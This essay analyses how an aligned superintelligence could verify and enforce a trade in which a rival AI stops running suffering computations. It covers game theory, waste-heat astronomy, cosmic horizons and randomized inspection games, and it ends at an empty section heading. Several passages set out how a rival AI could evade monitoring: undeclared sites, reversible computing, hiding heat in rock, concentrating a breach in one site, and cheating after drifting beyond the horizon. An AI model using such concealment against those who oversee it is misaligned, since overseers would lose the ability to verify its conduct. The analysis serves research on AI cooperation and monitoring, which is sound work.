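# Verifying and enforcing moral trades between superintelligent agents

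## What a moral trade is and why it depends on trust

A moral trade is an exchange that is possible because the parties hold different moral views. Ordinary trade depends on differences in resources, tastes or needs, as when two children swap lunches because each prefers the other's. In a moral trade, at least one party makes a sacrifice so that someone else will act in a way the first party considers morally better. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term in *Moral Trade* (2015) with a story about two close friends.

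Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that fight global poverty, but he eats meat because it is a little more convenient and animals do not count under his moral theory. Each finds the other frustrating, so they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, will give them 1 percent of her income. With a small sacrifice, Paul now gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. Either can end the arrangement at any time. Because they trust each other, their only check is to ask each other once a year how it is going.

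Parties on much worse terms than Victoria and Paul could have the same reasons to trade. Suppose there are two superintelligent agents, AIs far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The aligned AI shares human moral concerns and regards suffering in digital minds as terrible. The rival has different goals and causes such suffering while pursuing them. The aligned AI could offer the rival something in exchange for stopping. A yearly question may be enough between friends, but it will not ensure that these two agents keep their deal, and it is far from obvious what would.

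Ord's definition covers this case if "moral views" includes the ultimate values of agents that may have no morality in the human sense. Ord allows for trades in which only one side acts from conviction. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to give up meat, and the stranger could agree just for the money. Ord calls this a mixed moral trade and reserves "pure" for trades whose result both parties regard as morally superior. The deal between the aligned AI and the rival is most naturally called mixed, because the rival only wants the resources.

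### Why opposed agents might prefer a deal

The rival could cause suffering without being cruel. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that builds worker robots or software subagents might therefore give them something like pain, if that made them work best. It might also simulate people, or the whole evolution of life on Earth, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel what happens to them. How much suffering would result is very uncertain, because it depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent agent would unintentionally produce a great deal of it if quite simple algorithms can suffer, but much less if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

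Indifference to suffering makes a trade easier, because an agent that produces suffering only as a by-product might agree to stop in return for little more than the resources a substitute requires. An agent that valued suffering for its own sake would demand much more.

A powerful agent that objects to what another agent does could try to defeat it instead of trading with it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) explains why fighting may be the worse choice even for an agent that cares nothing for its opponent's values. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to abolish that suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 to each. But the ecologists care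 more about the diversity of species than about the number of termites, so the welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that both sides would value this compromise at about 60, which they would get for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

Tomasik also sketches a deal much like the one between the aligned AI and the rival. He compares computations that suffer to pollution and applies the economist Ronald Coase's idea that polluters and the people they harm can bargain. Agents who want less suffering could offer the others stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for using painless algorithms, even slightly less efficient ones.

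Some agents would turn such offers down. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If M is all matter, half of it makes a brain worth M²/4, while an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent prefers to gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but he doesn't argue for this. He also concedes that when two agents are neutral about risk and want wholly incompatible things from the same resources, a guaranteed split is worth no more to them than a lottery with matching odds. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a similar view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They expect small gains from trade between agents that value every extra unit of resources equally and want very particular things done with it. They are much more hopeful about trades over digital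 welfare. If most agents care little about it but could improve it with few resources, a minority that does care could trade for large improvements.

A deal to prevent suffering computations is promising as long as the rival can reach its goals by a painless method that takes only slightly more resources. If the rival's goals require pain, it will demand more in return, possibly more than the aligned AI would give.

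### The deal in numbers

Suppose both agents measure gains and losses in units of a resource that either can use, such as energy. In each period, the rival can stop a process that produces suffering. It would lose 2 units by doing so, perhaps because the painless substitute runs more slowly, while the aligned AI values the change at 10 units. Both are better off if the aligned AI gives the rival any amount between 2 and 10 units in return, and they agree on 5. If both keep the agreement, the aligned AI gains 10 − 5 = 5 and the rival gains 5 − 2 = 3. Each can also cheat. The table lists the aligned AI's payoff first and the rival's second.

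| | Rival stops the process | Rival keeps running it |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI pays** | 5, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Aligned AI withholds payment** | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the aligned AI pays, the rival gets 3 by stopping and 5 by carrying on. If the aligned AI does not pay, the rival gets −2 by stopping and 0 by carrying on. Either way, the rival is 2 better off carrying on. Similarly, the aligned AI is 5 better off withholding the payment, whatever the rival does. Cheating therefore strictly dominates for both agents, meaning that each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If both cheat for this reason, both get 0, although the trade would have given the aligned AI 5 and the rival 3.

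The bottom right cell is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An aligned AI that started paying there would fall from 0 to −5, and a rival that stopped would fall from 0 to −2. The outcome where both parties perform is not an equilibrium, because the aligned AI could move from 5 to 10 by keeping its money, and the rival could move from 3 to 5 by carrying on.

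This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they fail to make a swap that would benefit them both. Any market has to overcome or avoid this problem. The dilemma does not require equal stakes. Each party only has to rank its own four outcomes in the right order, so nobody needs to compare the aligned AI's 10 with the rival's 2.

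Superintelligence does not by itself solve the trust problem. The argument from dominance assumes that each party knows its own payoffs, and a more intelligent agent will know them better. It also assumes that neither agent's choice depends on the other's, so it might not apply to agents that can read each other's source code.

Taking turns does not help in a single exchange. If the aligned AI pays first, the rival gets 3 by stopping or 5 by carrying on, so it carries on. If the rival stops first, the aligned AI gets 5 by paying or 10 by keeping its money, so it keeps its money. Whoever is to go first can foresee this and refuses. The order only determines who risks a loss, which would be 5 for the aligned AI or 2 for the rival.

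Political scientists have studied this problem in war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that war is costly, so rational states should nearly always have some settlement available that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons they may fail to reach it. One is private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a bargain but can't reach it because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege. The table describes a commitment problem. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability, and argues that both obstacles are especially likely there, partly because humans find AI systems hard to measure and interpret. Two superintelligences might understand each other much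 better, so the argument about information is less likely to apply to them than the argument about commitment.

### Factual and counterfactual trust

Ord divides the trust that a moral trade requires into two kinds. Factual trust is justified belief that the other party is doing what it agreed to do. Buyers and sellers of fruit also need some factual trust, since the banknote may be fake and the apples may go bad early, but custom mostly provides it. Trust is harder for Victoria because Paul has to keep his side of the deal for years, mostly when she can't see him. Ord thinks some moral trades require trust only briefly. Two people who swap votes, for example, need to trust each other only until both have voted.

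Counterfactual trust is justified belief that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing by paying him to do it. Paul himself may not know whether he would have given it up without the money. This problem rarely arises in everyday commerce, because a greengrocer wouldn't give away the vegetables for free.

The numbers show how much hangs on it. Suppose the rival was going to switch to a painless process this period for reasons of its own. The aligned AI pays 5 for a stop that it would have had for nothing, and ends 5 worse off than with no deal. The rival ends 5 better off. Those are the payoffs of a deal in which only the rival cheats, and yet the rival has kept every promise it made. An inspector could search all its computers and find nothing wrong. (A rival that expects payment may also start up processes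 that it would otherwise have done without.)

Ord observes that contract law seems powerless against this problem, and that a longer deal makes it worse because nobody can say with much confidence what another party would have been doing many years from now. He thinks the problem is smallest when the deal lasts about a year and the parties are friends, or know each other's character well enough to believe each other's honest guesses. A permanent deal between agents with opposed values has neither advantage, but it is easier to trust in one respect, because friends often want to help each other and so might have done the same thing without a deal. An agent indifferent to suffering is more like the greengrocer than like Paul, since it has no moral reason to stop causing suffering and stopping would leave it somewhat worse off. This is evidence that it would have carried on without the deal,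 though it might still have stopped for the sake of its own efficiency.

### Verification, enforcement and commitment

Agents that cannot trust each other need a substitute for trust. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party complies. A United Nations paper on verifying arms agreements divides it into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and judging whether a party has met its obligations. Verification only produces knowledge, so an aligned AI with a perfect view of every computer its rival owns might see the forbidden process restart and have no remedy except to stop delivering its side of the trade.

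Enforcement is whatever makes a breach impossible or unprofitable. Ord gives the example of a film actor who signs a contract. No court will force the actor to make the film, but walking out costs money. In the numerical example, the rival would do better to stop than to cheat if cheating were certain to bring a penalty above 2. For the aligned AI, which saves 5 by cheating, the penalty would have to be above 5. Certainty matters because a penalty deters nothing if nobody ever has grounds to impose it. Escrow and the prospect of further deals, which Ord also discusses, likewise deter cheating only if a breach might be discovered.

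A commitment device is an arrangement that an agent voluntarily makes in advance to remove or penalise its own option of breaking a promise. It is a form of enforcement, and agents usually adopt it to make their promises credible. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, uses "credibility" for the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Suppose the rival rebuilds itself so that it can no longer run the forbidden process. The aligned AI would not then have to watch it every period, but it would need good evidence that the rebuilding was real and that no unmodified copy of the rival survived elsewhere, which may be easier to verify.

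### Buying an absence

Rose can look at the cap in her hand and see that it is blue. The aligned AI is trading for its rival not to run a forbidden process, which is harder to verify. Seeing the process once would prove a breach, but repeatedly finding no sign of it would not prove compliance, because the rival could be running it somewhere the aligned AI has not looked, perhaps in a distant star system or through undeclared computation, meaning computation on hardware or in a place that the rival has not disclosed.

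The absence also has to last. Once a customer has eaten an apple, the grocer cannot take it back. But a rival that stops today can start again tomorrow, so delivery is never complete.

The aligned AI also doesn't experience what it traded for. Someone who buys a rotten apple finds out on biting it, and ordinary markets rely heavily on buyers noticing when they have been cheated. If the rival cheats, the minds that suffer are inside the rival's machines and cannot complain to anyone outside. The aligned AI's own life is the same as if the rival had kept its word. Buyers of carbon offsets or humanely produced meat face a milder version of this problem, and they can turn to auditors and courts.

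The two superintelligences have no court above them. Fearon uses the word "anarchy" for the absence of an authority that can police agreements, and he complains that scholars cite it as a cause of war without saying how it prevents a settlement. In the case of the two AIs, it prevents one because each gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does, and nobody can change the payoffs. Tomasik admits that his hopes for compromise depend on robust mechanisms for making and maintaining deals. Peaceful societies have markets, contracts and courts for this, but he finds such mechanisms much harder to picture during the development of AI, especially if one faction has gained control of everything and faces no opposition. A weaker party might then be able to verify a breach but not do anything about it.

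It is easier for the rival to check that it has been paid than for the aligned AI to check that the rival has stopped what it agreed to stop. The rival can count the resources it receives, much as Paul could ask to see the receipts for Victoria's donations. The difference shrinks if the payment comes later. A rival that dismantles valuable machinery now, in return for 5 units in each of the next thousand periods, needs some reason to believe it will receive them. The difference also shrinks if the aligned AI pays by refraining from something, such as settling a region of space, because the rival then also has to check that something isn't happening.

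### Can superintelligence supply the missing contract?

The rival also has reason to worry, even though its partner is the moral one. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their outcomes, it would be wrong for the consequentialist to carry out its side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and a breach would not damage anyone's reputation. Once the rival has stopped for the period, giving it the 5 units that the aligned AI owes would do nothing for the minds already spared, and those units could relieve suffering somewhere else. A rival that knows it is dealing with a consequentialist therefore has good reason to demand the units first, and the aligned AI has good reason to refuse.

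Ord adds that someone with a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises may find moral trade easier, since others can count on them to follow through. An aligned AI built with such a rule would be a better trading partner than one that reconsidered at every step whether to keep its promises. But the other agent would have to know that the AI had the rule, and a consequentialist that wanted the deal would also claim to have it.

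Moorhouse and MacAskill are more optimistic. They expect some of today's obstacles to trade to disappear, and write that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts" that would avoid the problem of a lack of trust, though they give the idea only one sentence. MacAskill describes a mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in which the parties write a treaty and train an AI whose goal is to uphold it. They give the AI the power to enforce the terms and store copies of it in several places. They periodically reload the original so that it can check whether later versions have drifted from the treaty. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves this way indefinitely. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* also suggests using AI for arbitration, monitoring and enforcement, partly because ordinary courts typically will not enforce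 even a contract over someone's future income.

If this worked, it would change the payoffs in the table, because neither agent could expect to keep the gains from cheating. But MacAskill says the two countries would need a verifiable agreement that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot on both sides was aligned with the treaty. He believes that future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, would make this possible in principle. The aligned AI and the rival would each have to be able to examine the other's enforcers and be confident that it had seen all of them. Enforcers in all the rival's declared data centres could not prevent cheating in an undeclared one. Even a contract with no such gaps would secure only factual trust. It could compel the rival to stop the process, but it could not show that the rival would have run the process without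 the deal.

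## Observing a rival's territory from a distance

The least intrusive way for the aligned AI to check on its rival is to watch from outside, which requires neither the rival's permission nor access to its systems. A telescope can detect only the physical side effects of computation. A computer uses energy and matter and gives off heat, so an observer can measure these and try to work out how much computing is going on.

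In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for alien civilisations by searching for structures that surround a star and collect its light, now called Dyson spheres. Such a structure would dim the star by absorbing its light. It would also glow in the infrared. Unless the owner stores the collected energy or beams it elsewhere, all of it ends up as heat, which the structure has to radiate away or keep getting hotter. The infrared glow is therefore a rough measure of the power the owner is using.

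A rival might get its energy from black holes instead of starlight. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, far more than the nuclear reactions in stars. An observer would then see no stars dimming, but the rival would still have to give off waste heat.

### From heat to erased bits

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can release when it erases a bit. Erasing a bit means resetting it to zero, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory (roughly, its disorder) falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy elsewhere to rise by at least as much. If the surroundings have temperature T, the computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into them for each erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln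 2 is about 0.693.

At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times less, 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so one watt at 3 K is enough for about 3.5 × 10²² erasures every second.

Nobody knows how many erasures a suffering mind would need. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 10¹⁵ a second. One watt at 3 K could then run 35 million such minds. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Ord's figure for all the power humanity now controls, 12 trillion watts, is about three parts in a hundred trillion of that. To find a computation using that much power near a star, an observer would have to detect a very small addition to the star's light.

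Today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, and the rival's might too. A colder computer also needs more surface area to get rid of the same heat. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a black surface at 300 K needs only about 22 square centimetres to get rid of one watt. At 3 K, facing a sky at 2.7 K, it needs more than half a square kilometre. A very cold computer would be faint but large, and an observer might notice it passing in front of stars.

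### Why heat sets no ceiling on computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can do a great deal without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so in principle it can run without releasing any heat.

Any computation can be made reversible. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the standard method. The computer stores every intermediate result, writes out the answer, and then retraces its steps to restore its memory to its original state. Only setting the input and writing the output have to use up energy. In practice, a reversible computer must still erase some bits, which also uses energy, because it needs blank memory and has to correct errors. But lower temperatures and heavier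 components make errors rarer, so a careful builder can keep this energy use low.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that running a computation at a finite speed also produces heat through a kind of friction. Slower steps produce less of it. A rival that ran ten times as many computers at a tenth of the speed would do the same amount of computing with a tenth of the friction heat. It would need more hardware and have to wait longer for each result, but an ageless agent with a galaxy may have plenty of hardware and time.

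An observer cannot use a rival's waste heat to set an upper limit on how much the rival computes. At best, the heat limits how many bits the rival erases, and the rival could perform an enormous number of useful steps per erasure.

Matter sets a firmer limit, but only on memory. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster of galaxies with a mass of 10⁴³ kilograms could store at most about 10⁶⁹ bits, or 10²⁶ bits per kilogram, because matter is made of discrete particles. An observer can estimate large masses from their gravity, but this will not reveal a forbidden computer that weighs a tonne, or a planet that has been rebuilt as a computer, since the planet's mass stays the same.

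### Where the heat goes

Even the limit on erasures holds only if the heat comes out where an observer can see it. Sandberg and colleagues' argument about dormant aliens depends on this point. They suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating (the summer equivalent of hibernating) because the universe is still too warm. The energy needed for an erasure is proportional to temperature, and the background temperature of space will fall for about 1.4 trillion years, to a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore collect its resources and wait, emitting very little in the meantime.

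Bennett and colleagues reply that this assumes the entropy from erased bits has to go into the cosmic background. The universe today is full of objects that are out of equilibrium with one another and can absorb it instead. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the resulting entropy into the colder body until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, whatever the temperature of the cosmic background. Until a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference, it would gain nothing by waiting.

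The reply seems right about the present universe. (For the far future, Bennett and colleagues concede that their model of the cosmic background is crude, and that a better one might undercut both sides.)

On either view, the aligned AI has reason to worry about a rival that shows no activity. If waiting allows more computation, the rival may be saving its energy for a much larger run later. If it does not, the rival can compute today and put the heat into cold rock or gas inside its own territory. It could hide a small computation this way almost forever, but not one that used the power of a star. Warming a kilogram of rock by one degree takes roughly 1,000 joules, so a one-watt computer would need about 2 × 10²⁰ years to warm a rock with the mass of the Earth by one degree. The full output of the Sun would do it in 15 seconds.

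### A real search for waste heat

A search led from Uppsala University in Sweden shows how hard it is to find even very large structures. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched an initial sample of about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) for partial Dyson spheres that blocked at least 10 percent of a star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 700 K.

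About 320,000 of the stars were detected at the two infrared wavelengths where such a structure would be most obvious. The team compared these stars with 220,745 simulated combinations of star and sphere, and 11,243 of the stars were a good match. Software then removed stars in dusty clouds, and further checks removed very young stars, which are often surrounded by warm dust. The team also dropped stars with weak signals, then inspected images of the remaining 368 by eye. In 328 cases, light from another object had blended with the star's. Another 33 were irregular or lay in clouds of dust and gas. The other seven, labelled A to G, remained candidates, and all are small, dim stars called M dwarfs.

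Later work has cast doubt on four of the seven candidates. Ren, Garrett and Siemion, in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), searched existing radio surveys and found radio sources close to A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom give off detectable radio waves, so the researchers suspected that the sources were distant galaxies lying behind the stars. Sharper radio images confirmed this for G. Ren, Garrett and colleagues, in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), examined archived images of the other six. They found strong evidence of a background object for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but nothing clear for D, E or F.

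James Webb Space Telescope observations settled two of those, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, report that each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky. The satellite that collected the original infrared data blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so the galaxy's glow had looked like the star's. F, which this James Webb programme did not include, is the only one of the seven with no sign of contamination so far. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another paper from the project, found that all seven stars have the properties of ordinary M dwarfs.

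A false alarm that would waste some telescope time in astronomy could end a moral trade. If the aligned AI mistook a background galaxy for a breach and withheld what it owed, a rival that had kept its word would finish the period with a payoff of −2.

The search can also miss real structures. One that blocked 9 percent of the light of a star like the Sun would fall below the detection threshold, yet at 300 K it could power about 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. A rival that knew how the search filters out false alarms could also build around young, dusty stars, which those filters exclude. Superintelligent astronomers would have much better instruments, and the James Webb results show how much better instruments help. But detecting one watt rather than a tenth of a star's output would take an improvement of more than 25 orders of magnitude.

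### Late light and light that never arrives

Candidate E is about 900 light-years away. When the James Webb telescope observed it in September 2025, the light it collected had left the star in the twelfth century. If someone had built a Dyson sphere there in 1500, nobody on Earth could find out until about 2400.

An aligned AI monitoring a rival 900 light years away would learn of a breach 900 years late, and its response would take at least another 900 years to arrive. The rival would have at least 1,800 years to benefit from the breach, which may make cheating more tempting. The delay also hides growth, and Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway to the observer when the first light from its expansion arrives.

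Over much larger distances, some light never arrives. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so a signal sent today towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never reach it. Ord calculates the limits under the standard model of cosmology. The distances in the table are today's distances.

| Distance from Earth | What an observer on Earth can see | Can the observer affect it? |
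|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 billion light-years | Today's events, after a delay | Yes, and a reply can come back |
| 8.2 to 16.5 billion | Today's events, after a delay | Yes, but no reply can come back |
| 16.5 to 46.4 billion | Part of its past, but nothing from today onwards | No |
| 46.4 to 62.9 billion | Nothing yet, and later only part of its early history | No |
| Beyond 62.9 billion | Nothing, ever | No |

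The boundary at 16.5 billion light-years is the cosmic event horizon. If a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy, light leaving that galaxy today can never reach Earth. Astronomers can photograph many galaxies beyond the horizon, but only as they were long ago. Most galaxies in very deep photographs like the Hubble Deep Field are of this kind, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Ord estimates that humans could still affect less than 5 percent of observable galaxies. An aligned AI could see the other galaxies' past, but it could not reward or punish anyone there or see anything they do from now on.

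Travel is of limited help in observing distant territory. An observer who flies towards the edge of the reachable region could eventually see places that now lie up to 79.4 billion light-years from Earth. But a probe that leaves today and has to report back can go no further than 8.2 billion light-years, even at nearly the speed of light.

The rival could make a deal while it is nearby and then settle galaxies that later drift beyond the horizon. Measured by today's distances, the horizon closes in by about one light-year a year, putting about three more galaxies out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, an observer in the Milky Way will be able to affect only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together. A permanent deal about any galaxy outside the Local Group will therefore outlast the aligned AI's ability to monitor it.

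As a galaxy approaches the last moment of its history that an observer will ever see, events there appear to slow down, and its light grows redder and fainter. A rival there that kept its promise until that moment and broke it immediately afterwards would look honest for as long as the observer could see it.

Ord describes a similar strategy for aliens that want to stay unnoticed. They could spread quietly from galaxy to galaxy and delay visible activity in each one until light from that activity could no longer leave the region they will eventually settle. A patient civilisation might lose little by waiting, because the starlight it wastes may be only a small part of the energy it could harness.

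These horizons depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, behaves differently enough from the standard model, there may be no limit on how many galaxies a signal can reach. Signals would still take time to travel between galaxies.

### Which deals an outside observer could check

Suppose the rival is nearby and the aligned AI has excellent telescopes. The AI can measure the waste heat around a star and conclude that the rival is using all 4 × 10²⁶ watts, but it can't tell from the heat what the power is used for. A computer's glow depends on its temperature and surface, not on what it is computing. A simulation of the weather and a simulation of a person in agony could erase the same number of bits per second and give off the same heat.

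In the numerical example, honest behaviour could look worse than cheating. If the painless substitute takes more energy to do the same work, a rival that keeps its promise and switches to it will give off more heat than before. A drop in heat would prove little, since the rival might have moved the original process elsewhere or made it more efficient.

Telescopes are better suited to verifying broader bans. The aligned AI could compensate its rival for leaving a star alone, then watch for dimming and excess infrared light. Finding neither would be good evidence that nobody was using most of the star's power, though a machine drawing a few watts on an asteroid would go unnoticed. But a broader ban also forbids harmless uses of the star, so the rival will want more in return. If the rival loses 12 units instead of 2 by leaving the star alone, and the aligned AI still values the result at 10,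 no amount of compensation would satisfy both.

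## Inspecting sites without exposing secrets

A telescope can't show what a computer is running, so the aligned AI has to examine it up close. It could send robots, sensors or copies of itself as inspectors, but only if the rival agrees to let them in.

To begin an inspection, the rival declares every site where it has computing hardware and what runs there. The aligned AI then picks some of these sites at random. It must wait until the list is final, because a rival that knew the selection in advance could keep the forbidden process away from those sites. Next, the rival admits the inspectors, quickly enough that it has no time to move or erase anything. They measure what they find and compare it with the declaration. Meanwhile, the aligned AI looks for sites missing from the list.

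In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) outline how inspecting nuclear warheads without exposing secrets could begin. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and, together with their hosts, take a randomly selected weapon. Both sides then escort it under tamper-proof seals to the measurement site, so nobody can swap it on the way.

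### How many sites to visit

Suppose the rival declares 1,000 sites and runs the forbidden process at 10 of them, and the aligned AI visits 100 at random. It finds nothing only if all 10 are among the 900 sites it skips. The chance of skipping the first is 900/1,000, the chance of skipping the second if the first was skipped is 899/999, and so on down to 891/991 for the tenth. The product is about 0.35, so the aligned AI finds at least one violation about 65 percent of the time. With 300 visits, it does so about 97 percent of the time.

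The rival can lower these odds by moving everything into one site. The aligned AI would then have only a 10 percent chance of finding that site with 100 visits, and a 30 percent chance with 300. To be 95 percent sure of finding it, the aligned AI would have to visit 950 of the 1,000 sites.

How far a rival can concentrate a breach depends on what the deal forbids. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they produce nuclear material slowly. Nothing comparable limits digital suffering. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a very efficient computer could run 35 million suffering minds on a single watt. The rival might fit everything it wants to run into one of its 1,000 sites, and perhaps into a single cabinet. A random sample of sites is good at detecting cheating spread across many of them, but is much less likely to detect the same amount of suffering at just one.

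Repeating the inspections makes detection more likely. If the aligned AI draws a new random sample of 100 sites every period, a single bad site has less than a 5 percent chance of escaping detection for 29 periods in a row. The rival couldn't improve its chances by moving the process from site to site. But the process would run for ten periods on average before an inspection found it, and finding it would not undo the suffering.

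### Sites that are not on the list

This arithmetic doesn't cover a 1,001st site that the rival never declared. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

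Inspectors on the ground can miss such programmes too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors in the country for years after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme came to light because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Biological weapons and forbidden computations both need little space and can use equipment that also has innocent uses. But a superintelligence might have no defectors to expose it, because its subagents could all share its goals.

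The aligned AI could instead track computer chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips today, so governments could in principle track them too. This would work as long as the rival depended on a few known factories, but it would be much less useful against an agent that could build its own chip factory on any suitable asteroid.

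### The inspection game

Inspections also use resources, so the aligned AI has to decide how often to inspect. Game theorists have studied this decision since they began to analyse arms control in the 1960s, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Inspection games* (2002).

Suppose the aligned AI loses 1 unit whenever it inspects, and an inspection always catches a breach in time to stop the process before it does any harm. The aligned AI values the rival's compliance at 10 units, so it loses 10 from an unseen breach. The rival gains 2 from an unseen breach and loses 18 if the aligned AI catches it. The table shows both agents' payoffs, with the aligned AI's first, relative to a period in which the rival complies and nobody inspects.

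| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −18 |
| **Aligned AI does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No cell is stable. If the rival always complies, the aligned AI can save money by not inspecting, but then the rival should cheat. If the rival cheats, the aligned AI should inspect, but then the rival should comply.

In the only equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If the rival cheats with probability q, the aligned AI loses 10q units on average when it skips the inspection and 1 unit when it inspects. These losses are equal when q is 10 percent. If the aligned AI inspects with probability p, the rival gains 2(1 − p) − 18p, or 2 − 20p, on average by cheating and 0 by complying. These gains are equal when p is also 10 percent. So the rival cheats in 10 percent of periods, nine out of ten breaches go unseen, and the aligned AI loses 1 unit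 per period on average.

The aligned AI can do much better by announcing its inspection rate and sticking to it. At 11 percent, almost the same rate as before, cheating would earn the rival 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 on average, so the rival would comply every time. The aligned AI would then lose only 0.11 units per period, from the inspections themselves.

Michael Maschler published this idea in 1966, and von Stengel (2014) gives a general proof in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The proof assumes that the inspector prefers compliance to a breach. This is clearly true of the aligned AI, but it might not be true of an inspector who earned a bonus for each breach they caught.

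The inspection rate is hard to stick to. Once the rival reliably complies, every inspection looks like a waste of money, and an aligned AI that secretly stopped inspecting would save 0.11 units per period. A rival that suspected this would start cheating again. Maschler's solution was to let a roulette wheel, or any other random device whose odds both sides can check, decide in each period whether an inspection takes place. The rival must not see the result before it decides whether to cheat.

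Von Stengel also studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. With the payoffs above and one inspection for two periods, the aligned AI should inspect in the first period with a probability of 1 in 11 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If it inspects in the first, the rival can safely cheat in the second. More generally, the rival complies while inspections remain and cheats in every period after they run out, so a deal meant to last forever needs an unlimited supply of inspections.

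In von Stengel's model, the inspector can follow the best strategy without knowing about the breaches it has missed, if the penalty for each breach is proportional to what the rival would have gained from it. This is useful to the aligned AI, which might never find out about the breaches it missed.

In the game, an inspection always catches a breach, but a visit to one of 1,000 sites rarely would. If the rival has put everything in one site, the aligned AI needs 110 random visits per period to have an 11 percent chance of finding it. The trade is worth only 5 units per period to the aligned AI, so the inspections would use up the whole gain unless each visit took less than about 0.045 units. A larger penalty would reduce the number of visits needed.

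### What else the inspectors learn

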